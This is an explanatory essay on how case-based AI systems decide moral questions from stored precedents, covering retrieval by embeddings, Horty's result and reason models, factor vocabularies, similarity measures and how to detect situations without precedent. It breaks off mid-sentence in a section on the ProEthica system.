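# Novel situations with no close precedent in a case-based AI system

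## How a case-based AI system decides a moral question

A case-based AI system decides a new question by looking up similar questions that people have already judged and following their verdicts, much as courts in common-law countries do. A case is a description of a situation together with the verdict people gave on it. For moral questions, the situation is a user's request and its circumstances, and the verdict is that the assistant should help, refuse, or help on some condition. The stored collection of cases is a case repository, and a stored case becomes a precedent when the system accepts it as a reason for deciding a new situation the same way. The method works only to the extent that the repository holds similar cases, and users keep asking for things that nobody has judged before.

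### Why cases and not just rules

Developers steer language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) in large part with written rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models against a list of principles called a constitution, and OpenAI has a Model Spec for the same purpose. Anyone can read these documents, which is an advantage, but they can be hard to apply. For example, a University of Washington team working on case repositories asks on its project page what it would mean for a chatbot to be "harmless" in an online therapy setting, and whether the same answer could be legal for some users and illegal for others.

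In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) argues that telling a model to be just and fair adds nothing to what it already learned about those words from its training data, which nobody can easily inspect beforehand. He argues that developers can instead give the model a pattern to extend by supplying a set of decisions that people regard as just. Caputo concedes that the model still brings its own understanding of justice to these decisions. He compares it to a lawyer who knows what the words of a statute mean and turns to past decisions to see how courts have used them. He expects the model to be more predictable this way, since the people who chose the cases know what is in them. There is also a political argument for using cases, since people who would never agree on a principle can often agree on what to do in a particular case.

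Caputo also quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought anyone trying to regulate the future has two handicaps, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Cases help with the second, because a concrete story forces people to work out what they want. They don't obviously help with the first, because the people who fill a repository can foresee the future no better than the people who write a rule book.

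Cases also have some experimental support. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, told three open models, small by current standards, to reason about safety before answering. They gave the models either a long code of detailed safety rules or a short general rule plus illustrative cases. The long code made all three models less helpful on harmless requests. The cases prevented harmful answers better than the code did on all three, though often by a small margin. Under one jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to drop its refusals), attacks on the smaller of two LLaMA models succeeded 78% of the time with the long code, 72% with the cases and 44% with neither, so both made that model more vulnerable, the code more than the cases. Both helped a third model, Deepthought, where the same jailbreak's success rate fell from 84% to 56% with the code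 and to 48% with the cases.

Jin and colleagues think the long code's weakness arises because a model with a detailed list of hazards in its prompt concentrates on those hazards and misses harmful requests that the list leaves out. If that is right, long rule lists work worst on requests that nobody anticipated. Whether cases work better for such requests depends on how far a model can extend a case beyond its original situation.

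### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Case-based reasoning is much older than today's chatbots. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) credit Janet Kolodner at Yale with the first such program, CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. They illustrate the idea with a physician who examines a patient, remembers another patient from two weeks ago, and reuses the earlier patient's diagnosis and treatment. They add that the important symptoms must prompt the memory, not something like the patient's hair colour.

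Their survey describes the method as a cycle. The system first retrieves the most similar case or cases by identifying the features of the new problem, gathering the stored cases that match well enough, and choosing the best. It then reuses the old answer, copying it in simple sorting tasks but adapting it in harder ones to the differences between the two problems. Someone then revises the proposed answer by testing it in the real world, in a simulation or before a teacher, and repairing it if it fails. Finally, the system retains the result for use on similar problems. It does this even if the stored cases were no use and it had to ask its user, in which case it builds an entirely new case from the user's answer.

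Revision is the hardest step when the question is moral. A wrong medical treatment tends to become apparent, even if it takes months, because the patient stays ill, but a wrong moral verdict produces no comparable signal. Of the tests Aamodt and Plaza list, this leaves mainly the teacher, meaning people who accept or reject the verdict. If they err, the retain step stores their mistake as a precedent.

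### How to build a repository

The fullest plan for applying this to chatbots comes from the Washington team, which had a grant from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out a process for assembling judged cases and tried out much of it on requests to a chatbot for legal advice. They wanted verdicts on whether the assistant's answer was proper for the person asking, not on who would win in court. They meant the repository to be used alongside written principles.

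The researchers began with 33 seed questions. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems, and others came from case studies and case law. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American users says the company sells user data and runs ads, and asks what its legal strategy should include.

In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts from the US and the UK, three or four at a time. The experts saw seed questions alongside five stock responses, ranging from a content warning to a detailed answer with facts. They picked the responses they would be content for an ordinary member of the public to receive, then had to explain what their choice depended on. For the mobile game, it depended on where the game operates, whether children play it, what kind of data the company collects, whether the advertisers also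 collect data, and how the terms of service are worded. The team calls these considerations key dimensions, and Feng and colleagues report a total of 28 on a project poster.

The team used the dimensions to choose which details to vary, which they could not have done with verdicts alone. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, received a seed question and one dimension and rewrote the question with that detail changed. It produced three versions of the mobile game question by varying the advertisers' data practices: the advertisers collect no data, collect it independently, or collect it and share it with the company. The team considered this task manageable for a language model because it only has to change details in an existing story. That restriction also keeps the variants close to their seed questions, and they may not fill real gaps.

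In the last stage, crowd workers see a question with the five responses and rate each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also fix variants that make no sense. Feng and colleagues warn that some questions will make poor precedents no matter how many people rate them, for example because raters don't much care about the outcome or because the story lacks a key detail.

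The rating stage lagged behind the rest. In the workshop version of the paper, Feng and colleagues call the rating procedure "proposed", and the poster lists its pilot as a next step. According to the undated project page, rating is under way and results will follow. The documented output therefore consists of questions, dimensions and machine-written variants, which do not yet have the verdicts a system would need to use them as cases when deciding a moral question.

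### What became of the proposal

Caputo, who has since begun to collaborate with the team, wrote in spring 2024 that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. Two of the five authors, Chen and Zhang, had already tested the part of the approach that decides cases. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), they built a system that moderates online comments by following past decisions.

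Most of the team moved towards written policies. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024) describes a process in which a group drafts a policy for a model, tests the resulting behaviour immediately and debates the wording before anyone trains a model on it. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 workshops in which OpenAI and outside researchers drafted policies with nine mental health experts. They then turned the process into a software tool, *PolicyPad*, and had 22 experts in mental health and law try it. Four of the five researchers behind the 2023 proposal worked on PolicyPad. It uses cases as non-binding test scenarios. An expert writes a rule, sees what the model does with it in a realistic situation, and rewrites the rule. The team may have changed course less because cases failed than because the large developers already train on written policies, so experts who want influence have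 to write in that form.

AI companies have been deciding how chatbots should handle legal questions without waiting for a repository to guide them. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), an audit of 23 chatbot models released since 2023, argues that these companies' internal decisions are now moving the boundary around legal advice, which courts and bar authorities used to guard. Early models were trained to avoid such advice, but popular recent ones refuse less. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found some of the advice poor and at times dangerous, partly because the chatbots failed to ask for the relevant facts. The 2023 workshops had asked lawyers to identify these kinds of facts.

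### From a question to a verdict

In Chen and Zhang's account, a system with a finished repository gets from a new question to a verdict in three steps. Either a person or a language model can carry out the last two.

The system starts with retrieval, the step that picks the stored cases most similar to the new situation. A repository of everyday requests lacks the indexes and keywords that lawyers use to find cases, so the system compares the texts themselves using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text. It works like latitude and longitude, which place a town on a map so that towns with similar numbers lie close together, but it has hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two. The program that computes embeddings has learned from large amounts of writing to place texts with related content near each other. A question about lending a car to a brother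 will be close to one about lending a van to a cousin, even though they share few words, and far from one about tax on a pension. The system computes the embedding of the new question, measures its distance to every stored case, and returns the nearest ones. Chen and Zhang had it return 15. They describe distance between embeddings as a reasonable proxy for relevance, but a nearby case may still not be relevant.

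The next step is selection, in which a person, or a language model with suitable instructions, decides whether each retrieved case is a precedent. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision now, but not if some critical detail differs so that the reasons for the old verdict no longer hold. Chen and Zhang point out that a case can fail to apply even when its verdict would also be right for the new situation, since a dispute that involves a child may call for different arguments from one between adults and still end the same way.

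The third step derives the verdict from the remaining precedents. Chen and Zhang's system adopts the most common verdict among them, even when the precedents are split and judges would argue further.

Suppose the legal repository were complete and a user asked about a free quiz app that sells its users' data. Retrieval would bring up the mobile game and its variants. If the app carries no advertising, selection would discard the variants that depend on what advertisers do. If schoolchildren use it, selection would keep the variants that involve minors. The verdicts on the remaining cases would determine how the assistant should answer. This process is straightforward and should work fairly well with a well-stocked repository.

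### The mother's chatbot

In a harder, invented case, a user asks an assistant to build a chatbot that imitates their late mother. The user hopes it will comfort their grieving 12-year-old brother. Nobody will tell the boy that he is talking to a machine, and the family agrees to the plan. The repository has many cases on families, grief, lying and software, but none on chatbots that imitate dead people.

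Retrieval runs as before and comes back with its nearest cases. Suppose that these (equally invented) are at the top:

- A daughter wanted help with a memorial film made from recordings of her late mother. The verdict was to help.
- A father wanted help with a story for his small son about a dead dog that had gone to live on a farm. The verdict was to help, but to suggest telling the truth.
- A shop wanted a customer service chatbot that would pass for a human employee. The verdict was to refuse.

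Each of these cases has something in common with the request: a dead mother, a comforting untruth for a child, or a machine that passes for a person. Their verdicts conflict. None of them involves a child who confides in an imitation of his mother, gets answers, and may go on doing so for months. People would presumably want to think about that combination before giving a verdict, and the repository has no record of anyone doing so.

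The ranking doesn't show any of this, because retrieval sorts the stored cases by distance and returns the nearest ones, however distant they are. A repository that held only parking disputes would also return a ranked list of the 15 nearest cases for the mother's chatbot.

Feng and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They write that new queries may have no closely related precedents and will then need to enter the repository as cases, and their poster lists inputs "distant from existing cases" as future work. Adding the request to the repository would help the next family that asks. For this family, the system already has a ranked list of cases, each with a verdict, and must itself detect that none of them fits.

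## What it means for a situation to have no precedent

A system can detect that no stored case fits the mother's chatbot only if its builders have defined what fitting means. Researchers in AI and law have worked on a definition since the 1980s, because lawyers often argue about whether an old decision controls a new dispute. These researchers describe a situation by its factors, the features that count for or against a verdict. In a request to an assistant, the family's agreement would be a factor for helping, and a plan to deceive the listener would be one against.

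### Four ways a question can look new

Suppose the repository contains a request to have a late grandfather's voice read one of his poems, and the verdict was to help because the family agreed. A teenager now types "can u make grandad do his poem, hes dead but mum says its fine". The wording is unfamiliar, but every factor is the same, so the old verdict applies. If retrieval misses the match, the builders need to improve the search.

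A situation can also lack precedent because it combines known factors in a new way. In *Evaluating Novel Arguments in Case Models*, Fungwacharakorn, Paulino-Passos and colleagues illustrate this with a small store of knowledge in which animals that aren't big cannot fly, animals with wings can fly, and big animals cannot fly. The store doesn't determine whether a big animal with wings can fly, although both features are familiar. They call an argument novel when no stored case contains its premise. In the logical framework they start from, a novel argument is never valid. They consider this too strict for case-based reasoning, which must handle situations that match no stored case, so they propose a looser test that accepts some novel arguments.

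A situation can also have a factor that is missing from the repository's vocabulary. The people who listed the factors may have overlooked it, or no earlier request may have involved it. This is harder to notice than a new combination of known factors, because a description written in that vocabulary leaves the missing factor out.

Finally, the stored verdicts may contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example with two lawsuits. The plaintiff won the first. The second has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant, but the defendant won it. A later dispute with the same factors as either lawsuit would have a precedent for each side.

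Here there are too many precedents, and the system needs a way to choose between them. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) point out that real collections of legal cases may well contain such contradictions, and use the rank of the courts and the dates of the decisions to resolve them. For example, a higher court can overrule a lower court's decision, which then no longer binds anyone. Crowd workers who judge requests to a chatbot have no ranks, so a moral repository would need another way to decide which judgments take priority.

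The three cases retrieved for the mother's chatbot have different verdicts, but a person could accept all three without contradiction. A memorial film, a story about a dog and a shop's chatbot differ in ways that could justify treating them differently.

Only new combinations and unnamed factors count as novel here. A new combination can still have a precedent, and determining when it doesn't requires a more exact account of how a stored case constrains a new verdict.

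### The result model and the reason model

The usual account comes from the philosopher John Horty, who developed two models of precedent. Both treat a case as the factors favoring each side, together with an outcome.

Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, explains that under the result model, a precedent forces a decision if every difference between the two situations makes the new one support that decision more strongly. In terms of factors, the new situation must have all the factors that supported the winning side and no opposing factors beyond those in the precedent. If the stored cases force neither verdict, both are allowed and the situation is open.

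Prakken's example concerns the misuse of trade secrets, with two stored cases:

- In Case 1 the plaintiff won. The defendant had deceived the plaintiff, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders.
- In Case 2 the defendant won. The defendant had bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but again the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it.

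In a new dispute, the defendant bribed an employee and the plaintiff had taken security measures, but anyone could reverse-engineer the product and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. The dispute shares factors with both precedents, but neither forces an outcome. Case 1 doesn't force a win for the plaintiff, because the new dispute involves no deception and adds reverse engineering. The new dispute also differs from Case 2, where the defendant won, because the plaintiff took security measures and the information isn't available elsewhere.

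The reason model adds the judge's reason, which is the factor or factors the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) represents a case as a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of factors, X the reason and x the outcome. Each case establishes a priority between reasons. X, and any larger set of factors for x that includes X, outranks the opposing factors in s and any subset of them. A court may decide a new situation either way as long as its decision doesn't establish a priority that reverses one from a stored case. The situation is a forced case if only one outcome passes this test and an open case if both do.

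Liu and colleagues use the same two trade secret cases and give each a reason. In Case 1 the reason is the deception alone, so deception outranks availability elsewhere and disclosure combined. A new dispute might have the deception and both opposing factors but no security measures. The result model leaves this dispute open because the plaintiff lacks a factor that was present in Case 1, but under the reason model the plaintiff must win because the judge in Case 1 didn't rely on the security measures. The result model is the special case of the reason model in which the reason includes every factor for the winner.

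A repository that records reasons can therefore settle more situations than one that records only verdicts. Court cases provide some evidence that reasons carry useful information. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a precedent binds through its judges' arguments or through the similarity of its facts to the new case. *What About the Precedent* (2021) tests both views on cases from the European Court of Human Rights by training a model on either the facts or the arguments of the precedents and measuring how much information each shares with the outcome of the new case. The arguments share 0.38 nats with the outcome and the facts share 0.18 (a nat is about 1.4 bits). This is a correlation from one court, so it doesn't prove that the judges follow the older arguments, but it suggests that a repository of only facts and verdicts leaves out useful information. The numerical ratings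 that Feng and colleagues planned to collect don't record the rater's reason.

### The mother's chatbot in the reason model

Suppose the builders of a repository have listed four factors that bear on the mother's chatbot. Two favour helping:

- h1: the family agrees.
- h2: the purpose is to comfort someone.

Two favour declining:

- d1: the software imitates a real person.
- d2: the listener doesn't know that a machine is talking.

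The repository has two relevant cases, both invented. In case A, the grandfather's poem, the family agreed (h1), the software imitated a real person (d1), and everyone who heard the recording knew how it was made. The verdict was to help because the family agreed, which establishes that h1 outranks d1. In case B, a volunteer wanted the assistant to write comforting messages (h2) to lonely people who would think the volunteer was writing (d2). The verdict was to decline because the recipients wouldn't know that the assistant wrote the messages, so d2 outranks h2.

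The mother's chatbot has all four factors. To find out whether it is open, one takes each possible reason for either verdict and checks the resulting priority against cases A and B.

| Verdict | Reason | Priority this would establish | Consistent with A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | h1 | h1 over d1 and d2 together | Yes |
| Help | h2 | h2 over d1 and d2 together | No, case B puts d2 over h2 |
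| Help | h1 and h2 | h1 with h2 over d1 and d2 together | Yes |
| Decline | d1 | d1 over h1 and h2 together | No, case A puts h1 over d1 |
| Decline | d2 | d2 over h1 and h2 together | Yes |
| Decline | d1 and d2 | d1 with d2 over h1 and h2 together | Yes |

Helping and declining each have at least one supporting reason that is consistent with the precedents, so the situation is open. The decision depends on how the family's agreement compares with the listener's ignorance, and nobody has yet weighed the two. The precedents still rule out helping merely because the chatbot would be a comfort, and declining merely because it imitates a real person.

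If the family decides to tell the boy that he is talking to a machine, d2 no longer applies, which leaves h1 and h2 as reasons to help and d1 as the only reason to decline. Declining would rank d1 above h1 and h2 together, and therefore above h1 alone. That contradicts case A, so the system must help. No stored case has this combination of factors either, but the situation favours helping at least as much as case A did.

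With a fixed vocabulary of factors, a situation can be open only if its combination of factors is new, because a stored case forces its verdict on any situation with exactly the same factors. But stored cases also force verdicts on many new combinations. A system that treated every new combination as unprecedented would keep asking people questions they had in effect already answered.

A verdict on an open case also affects later cases. If people decide to help with the original chatbot because the family agrees, h1 will outrank d1 and d2 together, and the next family with the same request will have a forced case. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty similarly holds that courts are best understood as building a shared order of priority among reasons, one dispute at a time, rather than as writing and amending rules.

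### A factor outside the vocabulary

The grandfather's recording and the mother's chatbot differ in a way that none of the four factors covers. The recording contains a poem the grandfather wrote, while the chatbot may go on for years producing statements in the mother's name that she never made. It might tell the boy that she is proud of him, or that he should forgive his father. Many people would want to think about this before agreeing to build the chatbot, even if the boy knows he is talking to a machine.

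The reason model cannot detect the difference. Once the family tells the boy, the description is h1, h2, d1, and the model returns a forced case for helping. It cannot flag the case as doubtful, because the doubtful feature was never part of the input. This is worse than an open case, where the system can at least detect that the precedents don't decide the case.

Suppose someone adds d3, "the replica produces new statements", as a factor for declining. The situation now has h1, h2, d1 and d3. Helping because of h1 is still consistent with the stored cases, but so is declining because of d3, since neither A nor B compares d3 with anything. The forced case is now open, although the family's request hasn't changed.

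Adding the new factor, d3, means someone has to check which stored cases already had it. If the software in case A had also invented new lines for the grandfather, the people who judged that case would already have accepted d3, and helping would still be forced. Helping would also still be forced if the builders had decided that new statements count in favour of it.

A situation therefore has no precedent if it is open in the repository's vocabulary, or if it would be open once that vocabulary included every feature that people consider relevant. A program can check the first condition once someone has translated the request into factors. Prakken mentions early work on using language models for this translation. Checking the second condition requires someone to notice which relevant features the vocabulary lacks.

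### Close but open, distant but forced

Translating texts into factors removes most of what makes them look alike, so a new situation can read much like a stored case that doesn't control it, and the case that does control it can read quite differently.

Imagine a request that repeats case A almost word for word, with the same poem and the same family's consent, but adds one sentence: "His old friend at the care home will think it's a tape from the seventies." Any numerical measure of similarity would probably still rank case A first. But the added sentence brings in d2, so the factors are now h1, d1 and d2. The request is open because no stored case compares the family's agreement with a listener's ignorance.

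Suppose a museum wants an audio guide in the voice of the town's last lighthouse keeper. His children agree, a sign at the entrance explains that the voice is synthetic, and the guide reads a fixed script about fog signals and lamp oil. The request involves no grief, poem or grandfather, and a text search might instead return cases about tourism or exhibitions. But the request has exactly the same factors as case A, h1 and d1, so helping is forced.

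Prakken reports an experiment that gives some idea of how common open situations are in practice. The Dutch Central Driving License Office, which decides whether people are medically fit to drive, wanted to know whether case-based reasoning could support its decisions. The case base had 15,843 cases described by 123 dimensions, which are factors that can come in degrees, such as eyesight. The experiment used 80% of the cases as precedents and the other 20% as tests. Copying the decision of the most similar case gave the right answer 92% of the time.

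The other three methods used precedential constraint, the test for forced decisions. They differed only in what they did when the precedents did not single out one decision. Predicting "fit" in those situations gave 70% accuracy, predicting "unfit" gave 64%, and following the most similar case gave 91%.

These figures give a range for how often the precedents left a decision unsettled. Each unsettled test case counts as correct under exactly one of the two fixed guesses, so the sum of 70 and 64 counts the unsettled cases once and the correctly settled ones twice. Combined with the 91% figure, this means that between about half and two thirds of the test cases were unsettled, even with more than 12,000 precedents. That range includes any situations in which stored decisions forced both answers, so the share of open cases could be lower.

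Predictions based on similarity were right in more than eight in ten of the unsettled cases, so a case can be predictable even when precedent leaves it open. An office that handles thousands of medical files probably has habits that its past decisions don't strictly require, and predictions based on similarity can reflect those habits. Prakken warns that predictive accuracy is evidence of legal correctness only if the system and the humans apply the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way. The experiment also tested the method on files like the earlier ones, whereas a family that wants a replica of a dead parent may be making a kind of request that nobody has a habit of deciding yet.

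### Who chose the factors

Everything above takes the list of factors as given. A critic can object that whoever wrote the list has already decided much of the outcome, and within the model that is correct. Suppose the builders had recorded whether the imitated person consented while alive, instead of whether the family agrees. The grandfather had asked for his recording, but nobody ever asked the mother. Case A would then establish only that consent like the grandfather's outranks imitation. The chatbot that the boy knows to be a machine would have comfort on one side and imitation on the other, and no stored case compares those two. Helping, which was forced under the old list, would become an open question, even though the stories and verdicts in the repository had not changed.

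The level of detail of the factors has a similar effect. If builders use a few broad factors, precedent will force the outcome in most situations, including some that need closer examination. If they list every detail as a factor, hardly any case will control another, because some new detail will nearly always favour the other side.

The list must also say which side each factor favours, and people may disagree about that. Someone could argue that comfort counts against the mother's chatbot because it might keep the boy from accepting her death. Moving h2 to the other side would also turn the forced case into an open one. In *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026) call it potentially unrealistic, even in law, to assume that every feature in a case base has a known direction. Prakken notes that a program can learn the directions from data, which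 may work with thousands of driving licence decisions. A handful of judged cases on a moral question would be too little data to learn much from.

Written rules have the same problem. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, examines criticisms of analogical theories of precedent by supporters of strict rules, and argues that at best these criticisms apply equally well to rules. That seems right for this objection, since a person who writes a rule against "deceptive imitation of the dead" has also chosen which features matter and how broadly to describe them. But this only shows that cases are no worse than rules in this respect.

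A better defence of listing factors is that people can read the list and argue about it, which they can't do with the hundreds of numbers in an embedding. We at least know that the key dimensions Feng and colleagues collected came from their workshops with legal experts. But the list was unlikely to include a consideration that none of the seed questions raised.

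## How similarity is measured, and when a score shows that nothing fits

A case-based system ranks its stored cases by a score for how similar each one is to the new case. It could also use this score to detect when no precedent fits, by refusing to rely on the best match if its score is too low. This works only if the score depends on the same features as people's verdicts. Researchers have compared cases by the angle between their embeddings, the factors they share, the relations inside them, and their separate components. These measures can rank the same cases very differently.

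### The angle between two embeddings

The usual score for two embeddings is their cosine similarity. Each list of numbers defines an arrow from a common starting point, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products are 12 and 12, which add to 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the score is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

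A similarity score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. One embedding model may give it only to near-duplicates, while another gives it to almost any two polite requests in English. Builders therefore can't copy a cut-off from someone else's system.

### Shared factors and HYPO

If people have already listed the factors in each case, a program can simply count how many two cases share. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared factors by the number of factors that appear in either case:

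J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The grandfather's poem had two factors, the family's agreement and the imitation of a real person. The mother's chatbot has both plus two more, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

Counting gives every factor the same weight, which is hard to justify. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s for trade secret disputes, compares cases without counting. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* that everyday similarity is a poor guide to legal similarity. In one line of decisions, a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn were all relevantly similar to a car, because all were dangerous but not visibly so. HYPO therefore describes its 33 cases by 13 dimensions that matter in trade secret law, such as how many outsiders the plaintiff told. A typical case uses no more than four or five.

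*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes how HYPO compares a new dispute with stored cases. HYPO first lists the dimensions that apply to the dispute and the near misses, which are dimensions with only some of their conditions met. It then collects the stored cases that share any of these dimensions and arranges them in a diagram called a claim lattice, with the new dispute at the top. If D(c) is the set of dimensions that a stored case c shares with the new dispute, then c1 is more on point than c2 only if D(c1) contains everything in D(c2) and at least one more dimension.

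This rule leaves many pairs of cases unranked. In an example from Bench-Capon, the stored case Space Aero shares three dimensions with the new dispute, and another, Automated Systems, shares two. Counting shared dimensions would put Space Aero first, but HYPO ranks neither above the other because Automated Systems shares at least one dimension with the dispute that Space Aero does not.

Near misses show how much can depend on one fact. In Ashley and Rissland's example, a company had disclosed its secret to outsiders, and the most on-point cases favoured the defendant. The plaintiff in another case, Data General, won despite telling 6,000 outsiders, who had agreed to keep the secret. If the outsiders in the new dispute had also agreed, Data General would become the most on-point case and the plaintiff's position would improve sharply. A chatbot could use a similar list of near misses to choose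 which question to ask the user.

A count of shared factors misses this possibility because it treats a factor that nobody mentioned as absent. *Logical Comparison of Cases* instead calls a property of one case a distinction if the other case rules it out, and a relevance if the other case lacks it but doesn't rule it out. If the user never mentions what the family thinks of the chatbot, the family's agreement is a relevance, and the system shouldn't yet count it as a difference.

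HYPO orders cases without scoring them, so there is no number on which to set a cut-off. An empty lattice clearly shows that nothing fits, but a case needs only one shared dimension to be included in the lattice. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) says that similarity in law isn't fixed and can depend on one's viewpoint and desired outcome. An advocate can therefore pick the best cases for a client, but a system that has to choose between helping and refusing has no client to guide its selection.

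### One pair of requests, two scores

Suppose the repository contains this request: "Please write a birthday message to my sister in our father's voice. He approves." The verdict was to help. Another user now sends the same text, except that it ends with "He objects."

This example uses word counts instead of embeddings because the arithmetic is easier to check. Each request has 14 different words, each used once, and the two requests share 13 of them. The products of their word counts add up to 13 and each arrow has length √14, so the cosine is 13/14, or 0.93. The factors in the stored case are the imitation of a real person and that person's agreement, while those in the new request are the imitation and that person's objection. They share one factor out of three, so the Jaccard index is 0.33.

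A third user writes: "Record our office greeting as if the director were speaking. She signed off." This request shares only the word "our" with the stored one, so the cosine is 0.07. But both requests have the same two factors, the imitation of a real person and that person's agreement, so the Jaccard index is 1.

With a cosine cut-off of 0.8, the system would apply the stored verdict to the case where the father objects and report that nothing fits the director's greeting. A trained embedding is less crude than a word count and would probably place the greeting closer to the stored case. But it would probably also keep the father's approval and objection close together, since both texts are about the same birthday message.

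### Matching relations

A list of factors leaves out how the parts of a situation are connected, such as who harms whom and what causes what. Structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983, matches situations by these relations, largely regardless of what the things in them look like. *Neural Analogical Matching* (Crouse, Nakos and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the theory with the solar system and an early model of the atom. In both systems, a lighter body revolves around a heavier one that attracts it, although the sun doesn't resemble an atomic nucleus.

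The program receives each situation as a set of nested logical statements and pairs up their parts under four constraints:

- Each part of one situation can pair with at most one part of the other.
- Two statements can pair only if the things they are about also pair. If "the sun attracts the planet" matches "the nucleus attracts the electron", the sun must pair with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.
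- Relations must be identical, so "attracts" pairs only with "attracts". Functions such as mass and weight may differ if pairing them lets a larger match go through.
- The program prefers matches between deeply nested statements, such as a chain of causes, to matches between isolated facts.

Crouse and colleagues score a match M by taking every matched statement that isn't part of a larger matched statement and adding up their sizes:

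s(M) = Σ size(r), over all such top-level statements r

A statement's size is the number of parts in it, including nested parts. A part that belongs to several top-level statements counts once for each, so tightly connected matches score higher. The program then carries over whatever is true of the old situation and missing from the new one, including the verdict if the old situation is a judged case.

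### Food trucks, road safety and bombs

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, applied structure mapping to dilemmas from psychology experiments. In one, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert the convoy. The program, MoralDM, reached the same decision by analogy with a stored case about road safety, in which moving money to another area would save 200 lives there but lead to 50 deaths in the first area. The cases differ on the surface, but in both, one act saves a larger group and causes deaths in a smaller one.

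MoralDM compares a new dilemma with every stored one and divides each match score by the size of the scenario. A stored case counts only if its score exceeds a threshold and its outcomes are in roughly the same proportion as those in the new dilemma. The program picks the choice supported by the most qualifying cases. If no case qualifies, the analogy module gives no answer, and a separate module decides using written moral rules.

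In a test on eight scenarios, the two modules together matched the human majority every time. The analogy module failed on three, once because its memory was still empty and twice because the causal structure was too different from anything stored. In the last two, the program correctly detected that nothing fitted.

In a second test, the analogy module got 11 of 12 scenarios right, which may be less impressive than it sounds. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015), a follow-up from the same laboratory, excluded the group's other dilemmas because the right answer to them was always to do nothing, and a program could score well on them by chance.

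A third test is more informative about thresholds. Dehghani and colleagues built 254 case libraries from their eight solved scenarios, each containing one to seven cases, and tested the analogy module on the scenarios left out. Larger libraries produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer, but the share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, which was not a statistically significant change. According to Blass and Forbus, accuracy in this test never rose above 75%. With seven stored cases there are only eight possible tests, so the module seems to have answered all eight and got two wrong. Both wrong answers came from analogies that had passed the threshold. As the library grew, the program answered more often, but its answers did not become more reliable.

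Blass and Forbus used harder material, four pairs of dilemmas in which the two were very similar but had opposite verdicts. In one dilemma, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb, which would also kill one and save nine. People generally accepted throwing the bomb but rejected throwing the guest. A traditional explanation is the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids it as the means.

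Their program retrieves in two stages. A quick comparison of content picks up to three stored cases, and structure mapping then examines them closely. The researchers compared retrieval from a library of individual cases with retrieval from a library of generalizations. The program forms generalizations by merging similar cases, so that shared facts count for more and incidental ones, such as whether the danger is a bomb or a trolley, drop out. With five to seven training cases, retrieval from generalizations did better than retrieval from individual cases and as well as an exhaustive comparison with every case. With seven, it solved all the dilemmas. Retrieval from individual cases got somewhat worse as the library gained more similar cases with the opposite verdict.

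The program got a perfect score partly because it rejected any analogy that implied something already known to be false about the new dilemma, so it could only give the right answer or none. A real assistant has no such safeguard, because the false verdicts aren't known in advance. The researchers had also written rules that labeled each death beforehand as a means or a side effect, the fact that separates the twins. Structure mapping can use a decisive relation only if somebody has put it into the description; otherwise, this measure also rates the twins as alike.

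### Nine components of an engineering opinion

A component measure also compares texts, but separately for each aspect of a situation. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced ProEthica, which applies such a measure to engineering ethics. It uses the published opinions of the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which often cite earlier opinions as precedents.

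*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) splits each opinion into nine components: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. A language model extracts the entries for each component from the text, guided by a formal vocabulary that defines the components, and a user reviews them. In an opinion about an engineer who used AI for design work, "Engineer lacks AI competence" is a state, "Uses AI without verification" is an action, and "Verify AI-generated designs" is an obligation.

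The system then computes embeddings for each component separately, so two opinions get up to nine scores, s1 to s9. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average:

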